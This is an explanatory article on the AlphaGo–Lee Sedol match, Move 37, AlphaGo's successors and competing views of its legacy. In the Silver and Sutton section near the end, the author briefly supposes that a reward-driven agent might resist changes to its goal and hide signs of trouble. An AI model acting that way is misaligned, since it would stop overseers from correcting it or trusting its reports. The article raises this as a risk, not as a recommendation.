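# AlphaGo's tenth anniversary: what Demis Hassabis and Lee Sedol say the match began

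## The 2016 match and the 2026 anniversary posts

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, an ancient board game at which computers had never come close to the best humans. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought four years later. On 10 March 2026 Hassabis marked the anniversary with an essay on the laboratory's website, *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). In it he dates the modern era of AI from the match. He traces a line from a single move in game two to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, then to Gemini, Google's main AI model, and onwards to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. How much the later systems descend technically from AlphaGo is debatable.

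### Go, and why computers found it hard

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player removes an opponent's stone or connected group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that more than 40 million people play it.

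Go's rules are short, but the number of possible games is enormous. A player typically has about 200 moves to choose from, as Physics World noted at the time of the match, compared with about 35 in chess. To check every possible sequence of four moves (two by each side), a program has to examine about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go, and the gap widens with every further move. Hassabis puts the number of possible board positions in Go at 10<sup>170</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

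Go is hard for computers partly because it is too large to search to the end and partly because its positions are hard to evaluate. Chess is also too large to search to the end, but a chess program can stop after some moves and evaluate the position with a rough formula that gives each type of piece a value. Go has no such formula, because all the stones are alike and a stone's value can depend on stones across the board and on fights that haven't started yet. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, called the principles of Go "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess" and thought a programmer would have to either formalise good strategy or "design a learning program". Half a century later the best programs still played at the level of a strong amateur, and they had beaten top-ranked professionals only with a head start of four or five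 stones.

### What it means for a program to learn

DeepMind built a learning program whose main component was a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, usually called weights. The network takes in numbers (for Go, which points hold black stones and which hold white), multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces other numbers, such as a score for each possible move. A computer, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with a target, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would bring the output closer, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this millions of times.

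The source of the target depends on the kind of training. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers beforehand. For example, a Go network might get a position from an expert's game, with the expert's next move as the answer. This trains the network to imitate experts, and there is no particular reason for it to become much better than they are.

In reinforcement learning, the program isn't given the answers. It tries things and receives a reward when the result is good, which in Go means winning, and training makes the choices that led to the reward more likely. This is inefficient because a win after 200 moves doesn't show which moves led to it, and the program may need a huge number of games to find out. But it can find moves that no human has shown it. AlphaGo used both methods, learning first from human games and then from games against itself, together with a search through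 possible continuations.

A language model, the kind of system behind Gemini and ChatGPT, is a neural network too. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in vast amounts of text, which is much closer to copying an expert's moves than to playing against oneself. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, and any claim that AlphaGo influenced today's chatbots rests mostly on that later stage.

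### Seoul, 9–15 March 2016

In October 2015, AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. But Fan was ranked 2 dan, while Lee was 9 dan, the highest rank. Lee had turned professional at 12, had won 18 international titles, and was known for inventive, unconventional play. Hassabis calls him "world champion" in the essay, which is a little loose because Go has several international titles and no single world championship. When it announced the match, Google DeepMind (2016) described Lee as the top player of the past decade. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer compared AlphaGo after the Fan match to a child prodigy short of experience and expected Lee to win, and Lee himself expected to win by a "landslide".

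The games took place at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, on even terms, with a million dollars for the winner. The program ran on Google's servers in the United States. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, sat across from Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones on the board.

| Game | Date | Black (moves first) | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 186 |
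| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 280 |

All five games ended in resignation. Lee seemed to be in control for much of the first game but lost control in the last twenty minutes. The second game included Move 37, an AlphaGo move that commentators first took for a mistake and that is central to Hassabis's essay. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead in that game. The third game decided the match and ended the doubts that many professionals still had about AlphaGo's strength.

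Lee won game four. By the middle of the game, commentators thought his position was close to lost, but at move 78 he wedged a white stone into the centre. The Chinese champion Gu Li called it a "divine move". AlphaGo answered it badly, then played a string of poor moves, and resigned when its estimate of its winning chances dropped below 20%. The last game was also close. Hassabis conceded that the program had made a "bad mistake" early on, and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, recorded that commentators went back and forth until the end over who was leading. AlphaGo won the match clearly, 4–1, but in March 2016 it still had weaknesses that a great player could find. According to Wikipedia, Lee is the only human to have beaten AlphaGo in any of its 74 official games.

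### What Google published in March 2026

Hassabis's essay appeared ten years to the day after game two. It begins with the match and Move 37, covers the science systems DeepMind built afterwards, and ends with what Hassabis thinks AGI will require. Google DeepMind's podcast also marked the anniversary with an episode featuring Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo, and Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's scientific research.

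Lee contributed two sentences, which appear in the middle of Hassabis's essay. He calls AlphaGo "a definitive preview of the AI era" and a "roadmap from the future". The essay spells his name "Lee Sae Dol" and identifies him as an adjunct professor at UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan. No separate 2026 post by Lee has turned up on Google's blogs, and Google's Vietnamese version of the essay has only the same quotation from him.

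Around the time of Google Korea's twentieth anniversary, Lee looked back on the match in a longer first-person piece, *8 years later* (Lee, 2024). The company that won the match published both texts, which is relevant where Hassabis and Lee seem to agree. On 9 March 2026, Lee also demonstrated a Go-playing AI for the start-up Enhans in the hotel where the match took place. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that he described a shift from competing with AI to collaborating with it.

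Hassabis's claim in the essay that over 200 million people watched the match looks doubtful. He also wrote a post just after the match, which Google published in English and he signed in the Korean version. In that 2016 post, 200 million is the number of page views for a hashtag about the match on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, and one person can account for dozens of page views. For viewers in China, Hassabis gives only "tens of millions" in the same post.

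Hassabis gave a better figure at the time. On 10 March 2016 he tweeted that he had "just been told" that 60 million people had watched the first game online in China, and more than 100 million worldwide with television included. Engadget's *Google's Deepmind AI beats Go world champion for a second time* (2016) reproduced the tweet. The YouTube audience was much smaller. The stream of game one peaked at 99,896 viewers, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, and the Future of Life Institute put the total who had tuned in at over 1.2 million.

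Google's accounts from March 2016 don't support 200 million as a count of the people who watched the whole match. The total could have been that high, since different people may have watched different games, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AlphaGo* gives the same worldwide figure. "More than 100 million for the first game" is safer to repeat, although it is secondhand.

### The reunion in Seoul and the change at the top

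Hassabis returned to Seoul in late April 2026, for the first time in ten years. On 29 April, at a Google event in a city-centre hotel, he met Lee again and gave him a plaque of appreciation. According to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026), he called Move 37 the "most incredible moment" of the match and said AI might help to cure all diseases within 10 to 20 years. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026) reports that he told the audience he considers Seoul the place where the modern era of AI began. He also played a commemorative game against Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's leading professional.

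The match was Hassabis's only public engagement in South Korea in 2016. On his 2026 visit, he met President Lee Jae Myung and the heads of Samsung Electronics, SK, Hyundai and LG, as Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026) reported, and told his hosts that he expected AGI within five years.

He also came to sign an agreement with South Korea's science ministry, which the company announced on 27 April. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026), Google will open an "AI Campus" in its Seoul offices, where Korean researchers can work with its staff and use its science models. The first partners under discussion include Seoul National University and KAIST, the country's best-known science and technology institute. The company will also explore internships for Korean students and work with the Korean AI Safety Institute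 on research and best practices. The announcement opens with the AlphaGo match and returns to its "legacy" at the end. Hassabis's account of what began in Seoul helped Google both commemorate the match and promote its products.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google published the messages that he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, sent to staff. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains those messages, confirms that Hassabis handed day-to-day operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, who reports to Pichai. Hassabis continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture.

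Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported for *Fortune* that the next flagship Gemini model was running late and that several senior people had left, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold and went to the rival company Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news. None of this proves that anyone pushed Hassabis out. Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing such a role, and Nolan describes the change as formalising a move away from daily management. Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while".

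## How AlphaGo came to play Move 37

AlphaGo played black in game two. It placed Move 37 on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's white stones. Go players call this a shoulder hit and normally use it to press a stone towards the edge, where it can surround very little. But a shoulder hit on the fifth line leaves the opponent a broad strip of territory. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a retrospective for Go players, explains that the move therefore seemed to give Lee points instead of limiting them.

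AlphaGo first learned Go from human players, who hardly ever play where it placed Move 37. It found the move through a search that could override what it had learned from them. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), published in *Nature* six weeks before the match, is the main account of how that worked. It describes the version that beat Fan Hui. The version that played Lee had larger networks and more training, but broadly the same design.

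### Training the networks

DeepMind started with a policy network, a neural network that takes in a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the players' moves in about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an online Go server. This supervised training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. On positions kept out of the training data, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

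DeepMind gave the network facts that a Go player would want to know, such as how many empty points surround each group and how many stones a move would capture, so it didn't have to work everything out from the stones alone.

DeepMind then made a copy of this network and improved it by self-play. In each game, the network played an earlier version of itself, drawn at random from a pool so that it wouldn't merely learn the weaknesses of its latest version. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and training made all of the network's moves in a game somewhat more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. Good moves turn up more often in wins, so over enough games they became more probable. DeepMind ran 10,000 rounds of 128 games in one day, or 1.28 million games. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated humans.

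Silver and colleagues also tested the self-play network against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations before every move. The self-play network won 85% of the games without looking ahead. For comparison, they cite a network trained only on human games that had won 11% against Pachi. That network was earlier and weaker than the one self-play started from, so some of the improvement came from better imitation of human players. The self-play network's 80% score against its own starting point is a better measure of what self-play added.

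The last network, the value network, estimates the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, and it memorised them. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so the network could do well by recognising the game. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

DeepMind fixed this by generating more than 30 million new games and taking one position from each. The imitation network played the opening moves of each game up to a random point. The program then made one random legal move for variety, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. The value network trained on these positions had nearly the same error on them (0.226) as on new positions (0.234).

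Hassabis's figure in the anniversary essay, "hundreds of thousands of games against itself", is too low. The policy network alone played over a million, and the value network needed 30 million more. The error makes it seem that AlphaGo needed fewer games than it did, though it doesn't affect his argument much. For the Seoul version, DeepMind changed the source of the value network's games. The whole program, including its search, played them, and DeepMind repeated the cycle several times.

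### How the search picks a move

During a game, AlphaGo combines the networks in a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The search runs a great many simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't yet explored. AlphaGo then evaluates that position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, and a much simpler policy plays the game out to the end to see who wins. This simpler policy matches human moves only 24% of the time, but it chooses a move in two millionths of a second, while the policy network takes three thousandths. AlphaGo averages the two evaluations and uses the result to update its record of every move along the line.

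Silver and colleagues found that the version combining the two evaluations won at least 95% of its games against versions that lacked a component.

At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest score under this rule:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this move so far, from −1 (a sure loss) to +1 (a sure win).
- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
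- N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, whichever move they took.
- n is the number of those simulations that took this move.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. It was 5 in the Fan Hui match.

Q is higher for moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy network gives a high probability and that the search hasn't tried much. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, because n is in the denominator. It slowly grows while the search tries other moves, because N keeps rising.

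The rule only determines where the simulations go. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has simulated most often. This is safer than playing the move with the highest Q, since a rarely tried move can have a high average by luck. If the two moves differ, the program searches longer.

An example with invented numbers shows how the search can choose a very unlikely move. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, A and B. A is the move a human would expect. The policy network gives it a probability of 0.5, and its Q has settled at 0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. The network gives B a probability of 1 in 10,000. The search has never tried B, so assume its Q starts at 0, which corresponds to an even game. Nearly all the simulations so far have gone through A.

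| Simulations so far (N) | Score of A | Score of B, still untried |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.179 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 50,000 | 0.111 | 0.112 |

After about 50,000 simulations, B's score passes A's and the search tries B for the first time. (If the search had still not tried B after 100,000 simulations, B's bonus would have reached 0.16, or eight percentage points of winning chance.) Suppose B's simulations then average 0.20, a 60% chance of winning. B's bonus soon shrinks, but its score stays near 0.20 while A's stays below 0.12, so nearly every further simulation goes to B. After roughly another 50,000, B has more simulations than A, so AlphaGo plays B.

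If the first simulation of B had instead returned −0.20, the search wouldn't have tried the move again until nearly 1.5 million simulations had passed. An unlikely move gets few chances, and a wrong first evaluation can bury it. (The example ignores the randomness of single playouts, which makes this worse.)

AlphaGo had enough computing power for searches of this size. The distributed version that Silver and colleagues describe used 1,202 processors, and each processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second from an empty board. The program also reused the relevant part of its search from one move to the next and kept searching while its opponent was thinking.

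The P in this rule came from the network that imitated humans. When DeepMind used the stronger self-play network instead, the full program played worse. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had trained the network to settle on a single best one. Self-play still influenced the choice of moves, because the value network had learned from games that the self-play network finished.

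Hassabis's essay simplifies how AlphaGo chose its moves, saying that it learned which moves were plausible from human games and then from self-play, and picked the best of those. In the published design, only the human games determined which moves counted as plausible. Move 37 wasn't one of them by any normal standard, so AlphaGo could choose it only because its results in the search outweighed the human-trained network's low rating.

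The search also accounts for much of AlphaGo's strength. In DeepMind's internal tournament, the policy network alone had an Elo rating of 1,517, compared with 2,890 for the complete single-machine program. A lead of 230 points on this scale means winning about 79% of games.

### What "1 in 10,000" measures

On its web page about AlphaGo, DeepMind says Move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". That number is the policy network's estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move. It isn't the chance that AlphaGo would choose it, because AlphaGo didn't pick its moves by drawing from those probabilities.

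Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, asks how much chance was involved. Chance played some part, because the fast playouts are random and AlphaGo turns or mirrors the board in a randomly chosen way before evaluating each position. These effects mostly average out over many thousands of simulations, so AlphaGo would probably have played the same move again from the same position with the same thinking time, though the published design doesn't guarantee it.

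The one-in-10,000 estimate came from a network trained on human games. In the published version, those games were played by strong players on an internet server, not specifically by top professionals in title matches, and more than a third were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. So the figure doesn't mean that one in 10,000 players of Lee's standard would have found the move.

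A low probability also does not mean that a move is good. With 36 stones on the board and no captures, 325 points were empty, so a player choosing at random would pick any given point about once in 325 tries. The network gave Move 37 a probability about 30 times lower than that. Many terrible moves would get similar numbers, since strong players avoid those too. The figure shows that the move was very unusual, but not whether it was good or creative. A later section discusses whether it was creative.

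AlphaGo also rescaled the network's probabilities before using them, so the P in the search rule isn't exactly the 1 in 10,000 figure. The worked example treats the two as equal for simplicity.

### Was the move good, and was it decisive?

Later Go programs are much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, so analysts can use them to check its moves. The usual choice is KataGo, the leading open-source program. It learned by playing against itself, without the human games used to train AlphaGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo's design as similar to those of AlphaGo's successors.

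AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that the Go program KataGo would have played in exactly the same place, but only after another exchange (a move and its reply) elsewhere. Move 37 was therefore a strong move, even if its timing was slightly off, and the commentators who took it for a mistake were wrong.

Hassabis goes further in the essay, saying that the move "proved to be decisive" and that about a hundred moves later the stone was just where AlphaGo needed it. Go Magic's account gives this some support, since it describes how the stone linked distant parts of the board, helped several weak groups and prepared later attacks. But a well-placed stone near the middle of the board will usually prove useful at some point in a 211-move game, so its usefulness doesn't show that the game depended on it.

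If moves are judged perfectly, a good move keeps a player's winning chances the same, and only mistakes change them. Move 37 could have been decisive in this sense only if every alternative was clearly worse. AI Sensei's verdict suggests otherwise, since KataGo rated playing elsewhere first as acceptable. Amateurs who informally analysed the game with KataGo also found that the winning chances hardly moved and that Lee's reply was the one the engine preferred. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post drafted when AlphaGo led the match 2–0, had already argued that the move didn't win the game, and noted that one commentary had Lee ahead at times afterwards.

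The move may also have mattered through its effect on Lee. Bailey writes that Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply, which is a lot when each player has two hours. It might have unsettled him too, although nobody can measure how much that hurt his play. The evidence supports calling Move 37 strong and very surprising, but not decisive.

### Lee's Move 78

Lee's wedge at move 78 did turn game four, in which AlphaGo played black, in his favor. DeepMind's AlphaGo page gives the wedge the same probability as Move 37, 1 in 10,000.

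Move 78 probably shouldn't have worked. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, spent the next day with Redmond, the American professional who commentated on the match in English. Redmond had gone through the game carefully and was convinced that Black had an answer. Go Magic reports that modern engines agree with him and that Black was still comfortably ahead after the move. Lee won because AlphaGo didn't find the answer.

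Hassabis described the failure in Twitter messages, which NPR's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reproduced. AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at around 70%. The estimate only plunged at move 87, so AlphaGo played for eight moves on a badly wrong assessment of the game.

DeepMind's engineers were still trying to understand what had happened when Garlock met them the following morning, but the search rule may explain part of it. The bonus for an unlikely move depends on N, the number of simulations that have reached the position before it. N is large at the current position, so AlphaGo could eventually try its own Move 37. A few moves further ahead, N is much smaller because the simulations have spread over many lines, and the search may never try an unlikely reply by the opponent. AlphaGo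 could easily have played into the position before Move 78 without examining the wedge at all.

This explains why the move came as a surprise, but not why AlphaGo answered it wrongly. Once Lee had played the move, the search no longer had to predict it. It still had to find the right reply, which depended on predicting what Lee would do next. If the policy network also rated his best continuations as unlikely, the search could have missed them in the same way. A more accurate estimate from the value network might have corrected this, but its 70% estimate was too high. Perhaps few of its training games contained anything similar, though this is a guess, as is the exact combination of faults.

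AlphaGo's training helps explain why its moves got stranger once its estimate of its chances of winning had collapsed. The training rewarded winning and ignored the margin, so a loss by one point was as bad as a loss by fifty. A human who is losing will usually try to keep the game close, but when a program like AlphaGo rates every continuation as lost, it has little basis for choosing a sensible move over a silly one.

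Indifference to the margin can also make a sound decision look like a blunder. In game five, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that killed a group of its own stones, and its play seemed to be breaking down again. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on the game, Fan checked the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. Ten moves later the estimate was above 70%, and by move 144 it was 92%. Fan still calls the exchange foolish if the aim is to find the best move, but AlphaGo still won. In game four, by contrast, the program's estimate collapsed within eight moves.

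AlphaGo's policy network estimated that a human would almost never play either Move 37 or Move 78. Go engines rate Move 37 as a good move, although it changed little. Move 78 won the game for Lee Sedol, even though engines rate it as a bad move.

### What AlphaGo's successors did without

DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo after the match. An updated version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals around the new year, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's highest-rated player, 3–0. The programs that followed are more important to what AlphaGo started, because each removed the need for something AlphaGo had relied on.

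AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned without human games. DeepMind gave it only the rules, and it began by playing at random. DeepMind also removed the extra information about groups and captures, leaving only the stones as input, and dropped the fast playouts. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks.

AlphaGo had used search mainly to choose moves during play. AlphaGo Zero also used it to train the network, in place of the human experts' moves that AlphaGo had learned from. At every move of a self-play game, the program ran a search and recorded how often it had simulated each option. Training then adjusted the network to predict those proportions, along with the eventual winner. Since the search plays better than the network alone, training the network to match it makes the network better, which in turn makes the next search stronger.

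After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Go Magic estimates that the version Lee played would have needed a head start of about three stones for an even game against AlphaGo Zero. Human games had helped AlphaGo get started, but the result showed that a program could become far stronger without them.

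A program that learns without human games can miss moves like Move 37. If the network gives a move a tiny probability, the search rarely tries it, and the network never learns that it was good. AlphaGo Zero dealt with this by adding random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search during self-play, and AlphaZero kept the technique. KataGo adopted it too, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes it as a way to help the program discover unexpected moves. KataGo needs the noise because its version of the constant c is 1.1, compared with AlphaGo's 5, so its bonus for an untried move is less than a quarter as large.

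AlphaZero, the next program in the line, appeared in December 2017 without the features specific to Go. Its predecessors had relied on the fact that rotating or mirroring a Go board doesn't change the position. This isn't true of chess, where pawns move in only one direction. Without such shortcuts, the same method could learn chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go, with a separately trained network for each game. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat the leading shogi program and won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

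Hassabis writes in the essay that AlphaZero mastered chess in a matter of hours. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the practice games. He also says AlphaZero taught itself to master "any 2-player perfect information game" (one in which both players can see everything), but DeepMind's results covered only three games.

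AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out what position each move would lead to. MuZero, which DeepMind first described in 2019, learned to predict the consequences of moves instead. It represented the current position as a set of numbers and learned how each possible move would change them, keeping only what it needed to predict the reward, the likely next moves and the eventual result. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games, which have no simple rules for working out the next screen. MuZero still needed games with a clear score that it could play millions of times.

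## Three views of what AlphaGo started

People who know AlphaGo well disagree about why it succeeded, and so about what it started. Hassabis thinks the match showed that DeepMind's techniques were ready for science. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, once taught him. Both think the match showed how much a program can learn from its own experience. They think the field lost sight of this when it turned to training on human text. Sceptics think AlphaGo succeeded because Go has exact rules and one clear score, and most valuable work has neither.

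### Hassabis: the techniques were ready for science

Hassabis starts from the claim that AlphaGo did more than imitate experts, which matters to his argument because in science there is often nobody to imitate. If a program could find a strong Go move that professionals took for a mistake, a similar program might find a proof or a protein structure that scientists had missed. AlphaZero strengthened the case by finding interesting new chess strategies even though people had been analysing the game with powerful programs for decades.

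He then compares Go to nature because both involve a vast number of possibilities. AlphaGo couldn't examine every sequence of moves, so it learned which few were worth examining. Many scientific problems also have too many possibilities to check one by one. For example, a protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into one particular shape out of a vast number it could take. DeepMind took up the problem of predicting that shape after the match, and Hassabis says AlphaFold 2 "finally cracked" it in 2020. DeepMind has since released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis says more than 3 million researchers use them.

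Hassabis put the idea more precisely in his Nobel lecture in December 2024. He looks for problems with an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of which solutions are better, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. In Go, the measure is winning, and the rules are a perfect simulator. For proteins, the measure is how close the predicted positions of the atoms are to the real ones, and the data are the structures biologists had worked out in the laboratory over half a century. By these criteria, Go and protein folding are similar problems, even though only Go is a contest.

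The anniversary essay goes on to other systems, and the link that Hassabis draws to AlphaGo varies a lot from one to the next.

| System | What it does | Link to AlphaGo, according to Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts the shapes of proteins | AlphaGo showed AI's potential for problems this complex |
| AlphaProof | Proves mathematical statements in a formal language | "Most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture |
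| Gemini Deep Think | Works at length on hard problems | Won gold-medal marks at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a method "inspired by AlphaGo" |
| AlphaEvolve | Looks for better algorithms | Searches through computer code as AlphaGo searched through moves |
| AI co-scientist | Has several AI agents propose and debate hypotheses | Uses AlphaGo's "search and reasoning principles" |
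| Latest Gemini models | Handle text, images, audio, video and code | Use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero |

Only for AlphaProof does he name particular algorithms that carried over. For AlphaFold, the most celebrated system on the list, he names none.

Some of this is consistent with Hassabis's argument. He writes that Move 37 "catalyzed" later breakthroughs, and a famous success can do that even if later work doesn't use its methods. It can encourage a laboratory to attempt harder problems and the laboratory's owner to pay for them. But that kind of influence would offer little guidance on how to build AGI, and Hassabis wants to use AlphaGo's methods for that too.

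He gives the reason near the end of the essay. DeepMind's science systems are impressive but narrow, and he thinks problems like limitless clean energy or diseases nobody yet understands call for a general system that can connect different subjects and suggest hypotheses. He expects three components to be critical: Gemini's model of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools. For example, the system could call on AlphaFold for a protein's structure instead of working it out itself.

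AlphaGo could look ahead because the rules of Go determine exactly what position each move produces. Outside games, no rulebook specifies the results of actions, so a planning system needs a model that predicts them. MuZero learned to make such predictions for board games and Atari. Hassabis hopes that Gemini, which Google trained on video, images and sound as well as text, can make them for the physical world. A search algorithm would then use Gemini's predictions to test plans, much as AlphaGo tested moves.

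Hassabis calls Move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential but thinks original invention requires more. His test is whether a system could invent a game as good as Go. He doesn't say which of the three components would supply that ability. He calls the combination "critical for AGI", which allows that AGI may also need components nobody has found.

The essay doesn't discuss dangers, but Hassabis does elsewhere. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) introduces a 15-minute video in which he describes how AI learned chess and explains why he worries about AI going rogue. He therefore uses the history of self-taught game programs both as a reason for hope about science and as background to a warning.

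### Silver and Sutton: learning from experience

Sutton set out the principle behind the second view in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with him, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the investor Sonya Huang calls the essay "the bible of the field". Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps for a while and feels satisfying, but then a more general method overtakes it by using more computing power. He thinks two methods, search and learning, can keep improving as computers get faster.

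Some of Sutton's main examples come from games. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how humans understand chess. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning by self-play. Sutton concludes that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

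AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, fits the essay very well, though it appeared earlier. Ioannis Antonoglou, an engineer on AlphaGo, told Sequoia Capital that starting from random play gave "actually much better performance than AlphaGo".

Silver and Sutton applied the principle to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They divide recent AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned by acting in games and other artificial environments. In the era of human data, which began with large language models, developers trained systems on what people had written. This made the systems far more general, and Silver and Sutton accept that it was a great advance. But they think AI lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself. In the coming era of experience, they expect agents to learn mostly from the results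 of their own actions.

They give two reasons for thinking that human data can't take AI much further. The first is that developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. The second is that new theorems and technologies aren't in anything people have already written. Their thought experiment is a model that learned to reason by imitating people. It might have explained physical events by spirits if trained 5,000 years ago, or by Newton's mechanics if trained 300 years ago. To get past the beliefs of its time, a system has to make predictions, test them against the world and detect when they fail.

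The same criticism applies to the usual way of training a chatbot with human feedback, in which people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Silver and Sutton point out that the raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Someone who has eaten a cake knows more about the recipe than a cook who has only read it. If raters can't recognise a better idea, training on their ratings will discourage it. One might add that a system that learned Go from professional commentators' ratings would have learned never to play Move 37.

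Silver and Sutton propose four changes:

- Agents should learn over months or years of continuous activity. A chatbot usually handles each conversation as a separate episode and carries little over to the next.
- They should act on the world and observe it directly, by running software or operating laboratory equipment, for instance, as well as by exchanging text.
- Their rewards should come from measured results. A health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep.
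- They should plan with a model of what their actions will cause, and they may come to reason in ways that don't resemble human thought.

The reward is the hardest of these to get right. In Go, winning is the whole aim, but nobody wants an assistant that improves a heart rate regardless of what else it harms. Silver and Sutton suggest that a second neural network could choose and combine the measurements according to what the user asks for, and adjust the mixture when the user seems unhappy with the results. They take the standard example of an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because its reward counts paperclips, and argue that a system with an adjustable reward would change its goal in response to people's alarm long before then. This assumes that the agent lets people change its goal and doesn't learn to hide signs of trouble, but a powerful agent rewarded for measured results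 has some incentive to resist changes and hide those signs. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts by itself for long periods, and that an agent that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand.

Silver and Sutton also concede that the game-playing programs had a serious limitation. The programs did well on closed problems with a single, precise reward but never progressed to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. Silver and Sutton therefore agree with the sceptics about what AlphaGo lacked, but unlike the sceptics they think agents can now take on open-ended problems, partly because language models have given agents a way to use computers and other tools.

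In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton takes a harder line, putting language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He says they mainly lack the ability to keep learning, and argues that "all learning is continual." A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, however many people use it. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it acquires new ones. Sutton calls it "totally curable". He and Javed aim to build a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

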